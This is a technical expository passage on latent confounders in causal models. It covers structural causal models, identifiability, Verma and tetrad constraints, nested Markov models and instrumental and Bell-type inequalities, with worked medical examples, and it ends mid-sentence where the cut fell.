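# Latent confounders in learned causal models: how their placement affects fit, causal estimates and model checks

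## Causal models with unobserved variables

A causal model describes mathematically how some variables affect others. Researchers in medicine, economics and machine learning use such models to predict the effect of changing a variable, for instance by giving a drug to every patient. Almost all causal models include unmeasured variables. For example, a patient's natural resistance to a disease can influence both the treatment and the outcome without appearing in the records. The person who builds the model, or the algorithm that learns it, must specify which variables the unmeasured ones affect.

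### Mechanisms, graphs and interventions

Causal models with unobserved variables are usually formalized as structural causal models. *Estimating Causal Effects from Learned Causal Networks* (Raichev, Tian and colleagues, 2024) defines a structural causal model by four parts: latent variables, which are unmeasured and originate outside the model; observed variables; a function for each observed variable that computes its value from its direct causes; and a probability distribution over the latent variables, which are independent of one another. Drawing an arrow from each direct cause to its effect produces a directed acyclic graph, where "acyclic" means that no path along the arrows returns to its starting point. A variable's direct causes are called its parents.

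*On Pearl’s Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) gives an invented medical example. A quarter of patients have a natural resistance R to a disease. Resistance causes hypertension Z in 95% of resistant patients, and no other patients get hypertension. Doctors prescribe a drug X to 90% of patients with hypertension and to 10% of the rest. With the drug, all resistant patients survive (Y = 1) and all others die. Without it, 70% of resistant patients and 30% of the others survive. The arrows are R → Z → X → Y and R → Y, and R is latent.

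The graph splits the joint distribution into one factor per variable, each conditional on that variable's parents:

P(r, z, x, y) = P(r) · P(z | r) · P(x | z) · P(y | x, r)

Other unmeasured influences, such as whatever makes one doctor prescribe and another not, each touch a single observed variable, so the conditional probabilities absorb them. Since no record contains R, the data can reveal only the sum over its values, which is the observed distribution:

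P(z, x, y) = Σ_r P(r) · P(z | r) · P(x | z) · P(y | x, r)

When the latent variable is continuous, an integral replaces the sum. The marginal model of a graph is the set of all observed distributions that can be obtained this way.

An intervention sets a variable from outside. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, do(X = 1) replaces the function for X with the constant 1 and leaves every other function alone. In the product above, that deletes the factor P(x | z):

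P(r, z, y | do(x)) = P(r) · P(z | r) · P(y | x, r)

If everyone takes the drug, the resistant quarter survives, so P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) is 25%. If nobody takes it, survival is 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0.3, or 40%. The drug kills more people than it saves. The records suggest the reverse, since 74% of those who took the drug survived, against 32% of those who did not. The two formulas differ only in how they weight resistance:

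P(y | x) = Σ_r P(r | x) · P(y | x, r)

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_r P(r) · P(y | x, r)

Doctors follow hypertension and hypertension follows resistance, so 74% of the people on the drug are resistant, against 25% of the population.

Deleting one factor and keeping the rest assumes that the intervention leaves the remaining factors unchanged. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, call this assumption autonomy and point out that it can fail. For example, administering a treatment may change how patients behave or how they report the outcome, which would change the function for Y.

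### Reading independence off the graph

Two variables A and C are conditionally independent given B if knowing A adds no information about C once B is known, so that P(c | a, b) = P(c | b). The chain A → B → C has the joint distribution P(a) · P(b | a) · P(c | b), and dividing it by P(a, b) gives P(c | a, b) = P(c | b). The common cause A ← B → C has the joint distribution P(b) · P(a | b) · P(c | b), and the same division gives the same result. Both graphs therefore imply the same independence, and no amount of data on A, B and C can distinguish them without further assumptions.

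In a collider, A → B ← C, A and C are independent, but conditioning on B usually makes them dependent. The general rule is called d-separation. A set of variables blocks a path if the path contains a non-collider in the set, or a collider that is neither in the set nor an ancestor of anything in it. If the set blocks every path between two variables, they are independent given that set. The converse can fail because two influences may cancel exactly. Faithfulness is the assumption that no such cancellation occurs.

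In the drug example, Z blocks the chain from R to X, and the collider at Y blocks the only other path, so resistance and treatment are independent given hypertension. Likewise, Z and Y are independent given R and X. But checking either independence requires measuring R, and no conditional independence holds among the three observed variables alone. The graph has the shape known as the front-door model, for which Sachs, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) report no nontrivial constraints in *Deriving Complete Constraints in Hidden Variable Models*. The model is saturated, meaning it can produce every distribution of hypertension, treatment and survival. Other placements of a latent variable do constrain the observed distribution, through ordinary independences, Verma constraints or inequality constraints.

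### Latent confounders and identifiability

A latent confounder is a latent variable that influences two or more observed variables. Resistance is a latent confounder of hypertension and survival. If the hospital never recorded blood pressure, resistance would instead be a latent confounder of treatment and survival, because no observed variable would mediate its influence on treatment. A model's latent structure consists of the number of latent variables and which observed variables each one influences.

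Latent confounders can make it impossible to determine a causal effect from the graph and the observed distribution. Raichev and colleagues call the effect P(Y | do(X)) identifiable if any two structural causal models with the same graph and the same observed distribution also agree on that effect. Kivva, Novik and Kiyavash (2026) recall in *On the Incompleteness of do-calculus for Universal Identifiability* that the effect is always identifiable when every variable is observed. When some variables are latent, the effect may or may not be identifiable.

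It does hold in the drug example as long as hypertension is on record. Hypertension is not an effect of the drug, and it blocks the only path from X to Y that starts with an arrow into X. Those two conditions make up what Wang and colleagues present as the backdoor criterion, and when they hold, averaging over the population's hypertension rate gives the effect:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(z) · P(y | x, z)

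About 24% of patients have hypertension. Among patients who take the drug, all of those with hypertension survive, as do 1.6% of those without it. Weighting these survival rates by each group's share of patients gives the correct 25%. The calculation doesn't use resistance. Without data on hypertension, this average can't be computed and the effect is no longer identifiable.

For larger graphs, the ID algorithm returns a formula in observed probabilities whenever one exists. The rules behind it, Pearl's do-calculus, are sufficient for this classical problem. Kivva and colleagues prove that they are not sufficient when the input is an arbitrary collection of observational and experimental distributions, because some quantities have a unique value that no sequence of the rules can derive.

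### What it means to learn such a model

"Learned" can mean two things. Most often a person supplies the graph, and an algorithm estimates the parameters, that is, the conditional probabilities and the distributions of the latent variables. The usual yardstick is the likelihood, the probability that the model with parameters θ assigns to the recorded data. For n independent records v₁, …, vₙ its logarithm is

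log L(θ) = Σ_i log P_θ(v_i), with P_θ(v) = Σ_u P_θ(v, u)

With a large sample, maximizing the likelihood amounts to minimizing the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true observed distribution P and the model's version of it:

D(P ‖ P_θ) = Σ_v P(v) · log [P(v) / P_θ(v)]

The divergence is zero when the two distributions coincide and positive otherwise. Only observed distributions enter it, and no term refers to an intervention.

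In a typical procedure, Raichev and colleagues fix the graph, give each latent variable two possible values, and fit the probabilities from ten random starting points with expectation–maximization, an iterative method for data with missing variables. They then give the latent variables more values until the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) stops improving. This score improves as the likelihood rises and worsens with each added free parameter.

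When the algorithm also has to find the graph, it needs strong assumptions about the latent structure. *Score-Based Causal Discovery of Latent Variable Causal Models* (2026) gives two sets of assumptions. One requires every latent variable to have at least three observed children and every observed variable to have exactly one latent cause. Both sets exclude direct effects of one observed variable on another, which is a serious limitation if the goal is to learn the effect of a drug on survival.

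### Three errors in the latent part

A causal model can have the right number of latent variables but have arrows from them to the wrong observed variables. *Latent Variable Modeling for Robust Causal Effect Estimation* (2025) uses simulations to compare a latent variable that acts only on the outcome with one that acts on both treatment and outcome. When the data contained an unobserved confounder, only the model with a latent confounder recovered the true effect. The paper's method chooses the placement with the lower BIC score, a measure of penalized fit to the observed data. Whether this is sound depends on whether the two placements can differ in fit.

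A model can also have the wrong number of latent variables, because it omits one or contains an unnecessary one. *Graphs for margins of Bayesian networks* (Evans, 2015) shows that removing arrows from a graph never enlarges the set of distributions it can produce. Omitting a latent variable may therefore prevent the model from fitting. An unnecessary latent confounder never worsens the best attainable fit, but it can make an identifiable effect unidentifiable. *Identification of Causal Direction under an Arbitrary Number of Latent Confounders* (2025) varies both the true and the assumed number of confounders from zero to four, and finds that its method was generally most accurate at telling cause from effect when the two numbers matched.

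Finally, a latent variable with the right arrows can still have too few values, too few dimensions, or the wrong family of distributions. Evans warns that such choices may impose constraints on the observed data that have nothing to do with the causal graph. Suppose two observed variables with three values each have a single latent cause and no arrow between them. If the latent variable has two values, the 3 × 3 table of their joint probabilities is a sum of two products, so its rank is at most two, and most tables have rank three. With three latent values, every table becomes possible. A poor fit of the two-value model would therefore be evidence against the number of values, not the arrows.

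Extra latent dimensions can also compensate for a wrong functional form. *A Latent Factor Panel Approach to Spatiotemporal Causal Inference* (2025) tests a linear model on data in which the latent confounders act nonlinearly, and finds that it still works well if it gets additional latent dimensions. This is reassuring if the goal is only to estimate the effect, but it means that the number of latent dimensions in the fitted model may not match the true number of confounders.

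### Fit to observed data and predictions about interventions

The drug example shows that a model can fit perfectly and still give inaccurate causal estimates. Each model in the table can exactly reproduce the distribution of the variables it covers.

| Variables on record | Latent variable in the model | Predicted survival if everyone takes the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Hypertension, drug, survival | Influences hypertension and survival (correct) | 25% |
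| Hypertension, drug, survival | Influences drug and survival | 90% |
| Drug, survival | None | 74% |
| Drug, survival | Influences both, and the drug has no effect | 44% |

The 90% figure comes from moving one arrow, so that the latent variable acts on treatment instead of hypertension. Hypertension is then unrelated to the latent variable, and patients with and without hypertension would survive at the same rate if all of them took the drug. Among patients with hypertension, 90% took the drug and survived, so that common rate must be at least 90%. Among the others, 9.8% took it and died, so the rate cannot exceed 90.2%. The model with the misplaced arrow therefore gives a precise answer that is wrong by 65 percentage points. The data narrowly satisfy the inequality constraints that this graph implies.

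This problem does not depend on the particular numbers chosen. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that for every structural causal model there is another with the same observed distribution but different interventional distributions. Where the observed variables are dependent, they construct the other model by letting one latent variable determine all of them, with no arrows among them. This model fits perfectly and implies that intervening on one observed variable never changes another. They also describe two models in which X and Y are observed as independent fair coin flips, yet P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) is 1/2 in the first and 3/4 in the second, where latent confounding hides the effect exactly. Assuming faithfulness would rule out the second model, because it depends on a perfect cancellation, but would not rule out the wrong rows of the table.

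More flexible functions do not remove this limit. *The Causal-Neural Connection* (Xia, Lee and colleagues, 2021) shows that it also applies when the mechanisms are neural networks.

Bareinboim and colleagues add that causal inference is still possible, because assumptions about the graph can supply what the data lack. Raichev and colleagues state a theorem that if a learned model has the correct graph and reproduces the observed distribution, it gives the right answer to every identifiable question about interventions. This guarantee requires the correct latent structure, which nobody can observe. The central question is therefore what researchers can infer about interventions from a good fit to observed data when the latent structure is in doubt, and which checks, if any, could expose a mistake in that structure.

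## Equations that a latent structure imposes on observed data

Data can count against a latent structure only if the structure rules out some distributions of the observed variables. Many of these restrictions are equations between observed probabilities. Some of the equations follow from the causal graph alone, whatever kind of latent variable it contains. Others also require assumptions about the latent variable, such as that its effects are linear or that it takes only a few values.

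### Reducing the latent part to a standard form

A modeller can add any number of latent variables, with arrows among them and into them from observed variables, but most of these choices make no difference to the observed data. Evans proves in *Graphs for margins of Bayesian networks* that two simplifications leave the marginal model unchanged.

The first simplification removes the arrows into a latent variable. Suppose diet affects inflammation, which nobody measures, and inflammation affects blood pressure and heart disease. The modeller can replace the arrow from diet to inflammation with arrows from diet to blood pressure and to heart disease. The latent variable then stands for the other factors that determine inflammation. No information is lost, because diet and these factors together determine inflammation.

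The second simplification absorbs one latent variable into another. If one latent variable influences V1, V2 and V3, and another influences only V1 and V2, a single latent variable with two components can replace both. A latent variable with only one observed child is also unnecessary, because every observed variable already has its own noise.

After these steps, no latent variable has parents, each has at least two observed children, and no latent variable's children are a subset of another's. For a given set of arrows among the observed variables, this leaves nine possible latent structures with three observed variables and 114 with four. Evans also shows that the simplified graph gives the same predictions as the original about interventions on observed variables.

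An operation called latent projection does all the steps at once. It draws an arrow from one observed variable to another whenever a directed path connects them through latent variables only. It also joins two observed variables, usually with a double-headed edge, when such paths lead to both from the same latent variable. *On statistical and causal models associated with acyclic directed mixed graphs* (Zhao, 2026) credits the operation to a 1990 paper by Verma and Pearl. Two graphs with the same latent projection have the same marginal model, as long as the projection distinguishes one latent cause shared by three variables from three latent causes, each shared by a pair. This distinction affects only inequality constraints.

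Two observed variables are in the same district of a simplified graph if they remain connected through latent variables after every arrow that starts at an observed variable is deleted. An observed variable with no latent parent is a district by itself. *On the Testable Implications of Causal Models with Hidden Variables* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) shows that the observed distribution is a product with one factor per district. The sum over the latent variables splits this way because no latent variable has children in two districts.

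Each factor is the distribution of the district's variables when an intervention sets their observed parents outside the district. One can always compute it from observed data by listing all observed variables with causes before effects, then multiplying together the probability of each variable in the district given all earlier variables.

### Counting free parameters in a four-variable chain

Evans (2017), in *Margins of discrete Bayesian networks*, gives a medical interpretation of a chain of four variables, V1 → V2 → V3 → V4. V1 and V3 are successive treatments, V2 and V4 are the outcomes that follow them, and a latent variable U represents the patient's underlying health. If the four observed variables are binary, they have 16 joint probabilities, which must sum to one, so a saturated model has 15 free parameters.

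Without a latent variable, the observed distribution is

P(v1) · P(v2 | v1) · P(v3 | v2) · P(v4 | v3)

The first factor needs one number. Each of the other three needs two, one for each value of its parent, so the total is 1 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 7.

**If U affects V1 and V2**, these two variables form a district whose factor is their joint distribution P(v1, v2), which has three free parameters. V3 and V4 add two each, so the total is again 3 + 2 + 2 = 7. The chain without U could already produce every joint distribution of V1 and V2, so adding U doesn't change the marginal model, and no amount of observed data can reveal U. But the effect of V1 on V2 is no longer identifiable.

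When U confounds V2 and V3, the district factor is P(v2 | v1) · P(v3 | v1, v2). V1 appears in the second term because V2 is a collider between V1 and U, so among patients with the same V2, V1 carries information about U and therefore about V3. The second term needs four numbers instead of two, which brings the total to 1 + 2 + 4 + 2 = 9.

**U on V3 and V4.** V3 is a collider between V2 and U, and the district factor is P(v3 | v2) · P(v4 | v2, v3). The count is 1 + 2 + 2 + 4 = 9, the same as for U on V2 and V3, but the two models exclude different distributions. If V3 depends on V1 among records with the same V2, then U cannot act on V3 and V4 alone. If V4 depends on V2 among records with the same V3, then U cannot act on V2 and V3 alone.

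**U on V2 and V4.** V1 and V3 are now districts by themselves, with one and two free parameters. The factor for V2 and V4 is a distribution over four outcomes for each of the four combinations of v1 and v3, which would give 4 × 3 = 12 free parameters. Two requirements reduce this number:

- Setting V3 cannot affect V2, which comes earlier. This gives one equation for each value of V1.
- Once V3 is set, V1 cannot affect V4. This gives one equation for each value of V3.

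The district therefore has 12 − 4 = 8 free parameters, and the model has 1 + 2 + 8 = 11.

| U acts on | Free parameters | Independent equations | Conditional independences |
|---|---|---|---|
| No variable | 7 | 8 | V3 and V1 given V2; V4 and (V1, V2) given V3 |
| V1 and V2 | 7 | 8 | V3 and V1 given V2; V4 and (V1, V2) given V3 |
| V2 and V3 | 9 | 6 | V4 and (V1, V2) given V3 |
| V3 and V4 | 9 | 6 | (V3, V4) and V1 given V2 |
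| V2 and V4 | 11 | 4 | V3 and V1 given V2 |

Some of these models also have inequality constraints, which restrict the values of the free parameters but do not reduce their number. In the first four rows, the conditional independences account for all the equations. In the last row, the independence of V3 and V1 given V2 gives only two of the four equations, one for each value of V2.

### The Verma constraint

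The two remaining equations in the last row are a Verma constraint. The statistician James Robins described this kind of constraint in 1986, and it takes its name from Verma and Pearl's later work. Tian and Pearl derive it by writing the district factor in two ways. With U on V2 and V4, the observed distribution is

P(v1, v2, v3, v4) = P(v1) · P(v3 | v2) · Q(v2, v4 | v1, v3)

where the district factor Q is

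Q(v2, v4 | v1, v3) = Σ_u P(u) · P(v2 | v1, u) · P(v4 | v3, u)

Dividing the observed distribution by P(v1) · P(v3 | v2) expresses the same factor in observed probabilities:

Q(v2, v4 | v1, v3) = P(v2 | v1) · P(v4 | v1, v2, v3)

Now sum both expressions over v2. In the expression with U, the probabilities P(v2 | v1, u) sum to one, which leaves Σ_u P(u) · P(v4 | v3, u). This does not contain v1. The sum of the observed expression must therefore be free of v1 as well:

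Σ_v2 P(v2 | v1) · P(v4 | v1, v2, v3) does not depend on v1

The derivation makes no assumption about U, and it works for observed variables with any number of values.

An invented example shows how this differs from an ordinary independence. Let V1 and U be fair coin flips, and let V2 equal 1 exactly when V1 and U differ. V3 equals V2 with probability 80% and otherwise takes the opposite value. When V3 = 1, the probability that V4 = 1 is 90% if U = 1 and 30% if U = 0.

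Among records with V3 = 1, V4 equals 1 in 78% of those with V1 = 0 and 42% of those with V1 = 1, so V4 depends on V1 given V3. This is because most records with V3 = 1 also have V2 = 1, which means U = 1 when V1 = 0 but U = 0 when V1 = 1. The sum in the Verma constraint instead weights the two values of V2 by P(v2 | v1), which is always one half. It gives 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 30% = 60% for both values of V1.

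Richardson, Evans and colleagues (2017) call this reweighting "fixing" V3 in *Nested Markov Properties for Acyclic Directed Mixed Graphs*. Fixing divides the joint distribution by the probability of V3 given the earlier variables, so that V3 no longer depends on them. In the new distribution, V4 is independent of V1 given V3. The operation is purely probabilistic, but if the graph is causal, it gives the distribution under do(V3 = v3), and the Verma constraint means that V1 has no effect on V4 once V3 is set.

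This makes it possible to detect some arrows that can't be detected from conditional independences. Tian and Pearl compare the chain with a graph that has an additional arrow V1 → V4. Both graphs imply only one conditional independence, between V1 and V3 given V2, but only the original chain implies the Verma constraint. In the example, if V1 = 1 directly raised the probability of V4 = 1 by five percentage points, the sum would be 60% for V1 = 0 and 65% for V1 = 1.

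Richardson and colleagues add an arrow V1 → V3 to the chain instead. This graph implies no conditional independences among the observed variables, so a learning algorithm that uses only them learns nothing about the graph. But the Verma constraint still holds, and it reduces the number of free parameters from 15 to 13.

### The nested Markov model

The nested Markov model of a graph is the set of distributions that satisfy all its conditional independences and all constraints of the Verma type. Its definition applies two steps repeatedly:

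1. Split the distribution into its district factors. Treat each factor as a smaller model in which the parents outside the district are fixed.
2. If a variable has no children in the current graph, sum it out. The resulting distribution must satisfy the constraints of the graph without that variable.

In the chain with U on V2 and V4, the second step cannot remove V2 at the start because V2 has a child, V3. The split into districts fixes V3 in the factor for V2 and V4, which removes the arrow from V2 to V3 and leaves V2 with no children. Summing out V2 then leaves V4 with V3 as its only parent. The result must therefore depend on V3 alone, which is the Verma constraint.

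Richardson and colleagues prove that the nested Markov model contains every observed distribution that a graph with latent variables can produce. Evans proves in *Margins of discrete Bayesian networks* that the latent variables imply no equations beyond those the two steps produce, provided that the observed variables are discrete and the latent variables are unrestricted. The marginal model and the nested Markov model then have the same number of free parameters and differ only by inequality constraints.

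His proof starts from the distribution in which all observed variables are independent and uniform, which belongs to both models. He shows that small changes to the latent variables can move the observed distribution in every direction that the nested Markov model allows. The marginal model therefore has as many dimensions as the nested Markov model, whereas a further independent equation would reduce that number.

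Sachs and colleagues get the same count for the chain with an algorithm that lists every way the observed variables could respond to their parents and derives all constraints from that list. In the district of V2 and V4, it finds exactly two equations that do not follow from conditional independences or the rules of probability, and both come from the Verma constraint.

Evans's theorem implies that if two graphs have the same nested Markov model, no equation between observed probabilities can distinguish them without assumptions about the form of the latent variables. The interpretation of a double-headed edge also matters little for these equations. Some researchers take the edge to mean that two variables have a latent common cause, others only that their noise terms are dependent. Zhao shows that the two interpretations can give different sets of distributions, but that both satisfy the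 nested Markov constraints when the variables are discrete.

### Equations that come from the form of the latent variable

If U influences all four variables and can take any form, the model is saturated, so the graph implies no equations. Evans notes that the same holds for hidden Markov models and models of evolutionary trees, once their latent variables are simplified and left unrestricted. These models are useful because they also make assumptions about the latent variables.

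A linear model with one latent factor is the classic case. Suppose each of four observed variables is a multiple of a latent variable H plus independent noise:

X_i = λ_i · H + ε_i, for i = 1, 2, 3, 4

The covariance of any two of them is c_ij = λ_i · λ_j · Var(H). Multiplying the covariances of two separate pairs gives the same product however the variables are paired:

c12 · c34 = c13 · c24 = c14 · c23

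These are the tetrad equations. *A generalized tetrad constraint for testing conditional independence given a latent variable* (Ying, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) traces them to the psychologist Charles Spearman, who argued in 1904 that a single general factor explained the correlations between pupils' grades in Classics, French, English and Mathematics.

The equations can be counted as they were for the chain. The covariance matrix of four variables contains ten distinct numbers, four variances and six covariances. If H has variance one, the model has eight parameters, four multipliers λ and four noise variances, which leaves two independent equations. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) uses the one-factor model to illustrate what conditional independence can miss, since no two observed variables become independent when the others are held constant.

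Tetrad equations can distinguish some placements of latent variables. *Learning Measurement Models for Unobserved Variables* (2012) lists the patterns for linear models:

- If one latent variable causes all four observed variables, all the tetrad equations hold.
- If one latent variable causes three of them and another causes the fourth, all the tetrad equations still hold, however the two latent variables are related.
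- If one latent variable causes X1 and X2 and another causes X3 and X4, only c13 · c24 = c14 · c23 holds in general.

In the last case, each of the four covariances in the equation that holds is between a child of one latent variable and a child of the other, so each contains the covariance of the two latent variables. The product c12 · c34 contains the variances of the latent variables instead. Tetrads can therefore reveal a split into two pairs, but they cannot show that the fourth variable has its own latent cause.

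The equations can also be stated in terms of matrix rank. When they all hold, the 2 × 2 block of covariances between any two of the variables and the other two has rank one. *Latent Variable Causal Discovery under Selection Bias* (2025) explains that in linear models, conditional independences are a special case of such rank constraints, which can reveal more about latent variables.

All of this depends on linearity. Ying and colleagues give an example in which a single latent variable U causes X, Y, Z and W, but X and Y also depend on U². With U and the noise terms standard normal, the difference between cov(X, Y) · cov(Z, W) and cov(X, W) · cov(Y, Z) is

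2 · α₂ · β₂ · γ₁ · η₁

where α₂ and β₂ are the coefficients of U² in X and Y, and γ₁ and η₁ are the coefficients of U in Z and W. The difference is zero only if one of these coefficients is zero. The equation cov(X, Z) · cov(Y, W) = cov(X, W) · cov(Y, Z) still holds. This is exactly the pattern of two latent variables with two children each, so a method that assumes linearity could infer the wrong number of latent variables from a curved effect.

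Their generalized constraint avoids the problem by replacing covariances with functions g(Z) and h(W) whose averages depend on U in the same way as Y's does. If U is the only source of dependence, Y, g(Z) and h(W) must all have the same average for each value of X. When g and h are linear, the classical tetrad equations follow. The method requires such functions to exist and be unique. For categorical data, they can be unique only if Z and W have the same number of categories.

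For discrete variables, the corresponding assumption limits the number of values U can take. The rank limit described earlier for a 3 × 3 table holds in general: if U has k values and is the only source of dependence between two observed variables, their table of joint probabilities has rank at most k. A table for two binary variables can't have rank above two, so the limit excludes nothing when k is two or more, but combining variables can make it informative. The joint probabilities of four binary variables form a 4 × 4 table, with the combinations of X1 and X2 as rows and those of X3 and X4 as columns. If U is binary, this table has rank at most two, while an unrestricted table can have rank four. *Learning Discrete Latent Variable Structures with Tensor Rank Conditions* (2024) extends the idea to tables with three or more dimensions. The rank equals the number of latent values if the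 distributions of the observed variables are assumed to differ enough between those values.

*Causal Clustering for 1-Factor Measurement Models on Data with Various Types* (2020) recalls that the tetrad equations also hold for binary variables with one binary latent cause U. The average of each observed variable takes only two values as U changes, and a straight line can always pass through two points, so the effect of U is linear. The rank limit, applied to each way of splitting the four variables into two pairs, implies the tetrad equations, but it is stricter because it also restricts how three or four of the variables vary together.

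The chain with U on V2 and V4 shows what such an assumption adds to the equations of the graph. Evans calculates that if U is binary, the full model has 12 parameters, but the observed distribution has only 10 dimensions instead of 11. The model has more parameters than the data can determine, and it still excludes distributions that the graph allows. He finds the extra equation with algebra software, as a cubic polynomial without an obvious interpretation. It is in fact a tetrad equation for the district factor. Let K(v1, v3) be the covariance of V2 and V4 under Q when V1 and V3 have the given values. With a binary U,

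K(v1, v3) = P(U = 0) · P(U = 1) · a(v1) · b(v3)

where a(v1) is the change in the probability of V2 = 1 when U goes from 0 to 1, and b(v3) is the corresponding change for V4. It follows that

K(0, 0) · K(1, 1) = K(0, 1) · K(1, 0)

If U has three values, this equation no longer has to hold, and the model regains its eleventh dimension. Data that violate the equation but satisfy both the Verma constraint and the independence of V1 and V3 given V2 are therefore evidence against a binary U, but they give no reason to move U to other variables.

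## Inequalities, and the difference between one shared cause and several pairwise ones

A causal graph with latent variables can rule out some observed distributions even if it implies no equations. The best-known example is the instrumental-variable graph, Z → X → Y, with a latent confounder U of X and Y. Suppose a hospital wants to measure the effect of a drug X on recovery Y. It randomly chooses whether to invite each patient by phone (Z = 0) or by letter (Z = 1) to take the drug. Patients decide whether to accept, and their general health U may influence both this decision and their recovery. Z is an instrument, meaning that it shares no causes with recovery and influences recovery only through the drug.

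### Response functions and the instrumental inequalities

With binary variables, a patient can react to the invitation in only four ways: always take the drug, never take it, take it only after a phone call, or take it only after a letter. Recovery can also depend on the drug in four ways: the patient always recovers, never recovers, recovers only with the drug, or recovers only without it. Each of these rules is a response function, which gives a variable's value for every combination of its observed parents' values.

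There are 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of response functions. Whatever U represents, it matters only because it affects which pair a patient has. A latent variable with 16 values can therefore replace it without changing the marginal model. If r(i, j) is the share of patients with response function i for X and j for Y, then

P(X = x, Y = y | Z = z) = Σ r(i, j)

where the sum covers all pairs in which i gives X = x when Z = z, and j gives Y = y when X = x.

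In this notation, P(X = 1, Y = 1 | Z = 0) is the share of patients who would take the drug after a phone call and who recover if they take it. P(X = 1, Y = 0 | Z = 1) is the share who would take it after a letter and who do not recover if they take it. Nobody belongs to both groups, because each patient either recovers with the drug or does not. The two shares therefore add up to at most 1. The same argument works for every x and y:

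P(X = x, Y = y | Z = 0) + P(X = x, Y = 1 − y | Z = 1) ≤ 1

These are the four instrumental inequalities. *On the Testability of Causal Models with Latent and Instrumental Variables* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 1995) derives them from a formula that covers variables with any finite number of values.

Now suppose 60% of the patients invited by phone take the drug and recover, and 60% of those invited by letter take it and do not recover. These proportions sum to 1.2. If the graph were right, at least 60% of all patients would recover with the drug and at least 60% would not, which is impossible, so no choice of U can produce these data.

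Pearl gives two possible explanations for a violation. The instrument may affect the outcome directly, for instance because the caller also gives advice on how to take the drug. Or the two may share a cause, for instance because staff prefer to phone healthier patients. The hospital chose the method at random, so only a direct effect can explain the violation.

*Graphical Methods for Inequality Constraints in Marginalized DAGs* (Evans, 2012) shows how to calculate a minimum size for this effect. At least 60% of patients would recover if everyone took the drug after a phone call, but at most 40% would recover if everyone took it after a letter. Among patients who all take the drug, a letter instead of a call must therefore lower recovery by at least 20 percentage points.

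A bad instrument often satisfies the inequalities. The two terms for X = 1 cannot exceed P(X = 1 | Z = 0) and P(X = 1 | Z = 1), so their sum can violate the inequality only if these two probabilities add up to more than 1. In a trial where everyone follows the assigned treatment, one probability is 0 and the other is 1, so the test cannot detect even a large direct effect of the assignment. Further assumptions can make the test stricter. If no patient would take the drug after a call but refuse it after a letter, everyone who takes the drug and recovers after a call would do the same after a letter. P(X = 1, Y = 1 | Z = 1) must then be at least as large as P(X = 1, Y = 1 | Z = 0).

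If X is continuous, such as a dose, the graph implies no constraints. Pearl conjectured this, and *Non-testability of instrument validity under continuous endogenous variables* (2018) proves it. One of Pearl's constructions shows why. Suppose Z lies between 0 and 1, U is uniform on the same range, and X is the fractional part of Z + U. X then has the same distribution for every value of Z, but someone who knew both X and U could recover Z by subtraction. A function of X and U can therefore make Y depend on Z in any way, without an arrow from Z to Y. With a binary X, this fails for patients who would make the same choice after a call as after a letter, because their X and U carry no information about Z.

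### An algorithm that finds every constraint

Sachs and colleagues extend the argument to any graph in which the observed variables have finitely many values and each district has at most one latent variable. Their algorithm takes as input the graph, in the standard form described earlier, and the number of values of each variable. It first lists the conditional independences. Then, for each district, it lists every combination of response functions and records the values the district's variables would take for each setting of their parents outside the district.

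Each combination gives a point whose coordinates are zeros and ones. The district factor is an average of these points, weighted by the probabilities of the combinations. The set of all such averages is a polytope, a shape with flat sides and corners. One can describe a polytope by its corners (vertices) or by the linear inequalities that bound it. For example, a triangle in the plane has three corners and is also the region where three linear inequalities hold. The algorithm takes the corners as input and computes the inequalities, along with any equations.

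In the instrumental-variable graph, the points have eight coordinates, one for each probability P(X = x, Y = y | Z = z). The 16 pairs of response functions give only 12 distinct points, because the data never include the outcome without the drug for a patient who always takes it, or the outcome with the drug for one who never takes it. The conversion returns two equations, which require the probabilities to sum to one for each value of Z, and 12 inequalities. Eight of the inequalities require the probabilities to be non-negative, and the other four are the instrumental inequalities.

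Sachs and colleagues prove that the list of constraints is complete if all observed probabilities are positive. Any distribution that the graph can produce satisfies the constraints, by construction. For the converse, take a distribution that satisfies them all:

1. Each district factor lies inside its polytope, so it is a weighted average of the corners.
2. Use these weights as the probabilities of the response functions in that district, and make the response functions of different districts independent.
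3. The resulting model has the right graph, and its observed distribution is the product of the district factors.
4. The conditional independences guarantee that this product equals the original distribution.

The second step requires that the response functions within a district can have any joint distribution. A single latent variable allows this, but several latent variables that each influence only part of the district may not. For such districts, Sachs and colleagues merge the latent variables into one. Merging can only enlarge the marginal model, so the resulting constraints are valid but may be incomplete.

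The largest example is the three-party Bell graph from quantum physics. Three experimenters each choose one of two settings and record a binary outcome, which depends on the experimenter's own setting and on a latent variable shared by all three outcomes. The algorithm finds 53,856 inequalities, all but 64 of them nontrivial. The conversion takes about 19 minutes on a laptop. Many of the inequalities differ only in how the experimenters, settings and outcomes are labelled, and grouping these leaves 46 classes.

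The number of combinations of response functions grows doubly exponentially with the number of parents, so the method suits small districts. Even in the instrumental-variable graph, the number of nontrivial inequalities rises from 4 to 36 to 144 as the number of values of Z increases from two to three to four.

### Two patterns that guarantee inequalities

Some inequalities are predictable from the graph without any computation. Sachs and colleagues prove that a district with one latent variable implies nontrivial inequalities if it contains either of two patterns:

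- **Instrumental pattern.** The district contains an arrow A → B, and a variable outside the district influences A. This influence may pass through other members of the district, but neither the outside variable nor any of these members may be a parent of B.
- **Bell pattern.** The district contains A and B, and each has its own cause outside the district. Within the district, neither cause has a path to the other variable.

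The four-variable chain V1 → V2 → V3 → V4 can show either pattern, depending on where U acts. The counts below are for binary variables.

| U acts on | Pattern | Nontrivial inequalities |
|---|---|---|
| V1 and V2 | None, because no variable outside the district influences it | 0 |
| V2 and V3 | Instrumental, with V1 as the instrument | 4 |
| V3 and V4 | Instrumental, with V2 as the instrument | 4 |
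| V2 and V4 | Bell, with V1 and V3 as the outside causes | 8 |

The Bell-type inequalities in the last row also follow from response functions. Write V2(0) and V2(1) for the values V2 would take under the two settings of V1, and V4(0) and V4(1) for the values V4 would take under the two settings of V3. If V2(0) = V4(0), V2(0) = V4(1) and V2(1) = V4(0), then V2(1) must equal V4(1) too. At most three of the following four statements can therefore be true of any patient: the three equalities just listed, and V2(1) ≠ V4(1). Their probabilities add up to at most 3:

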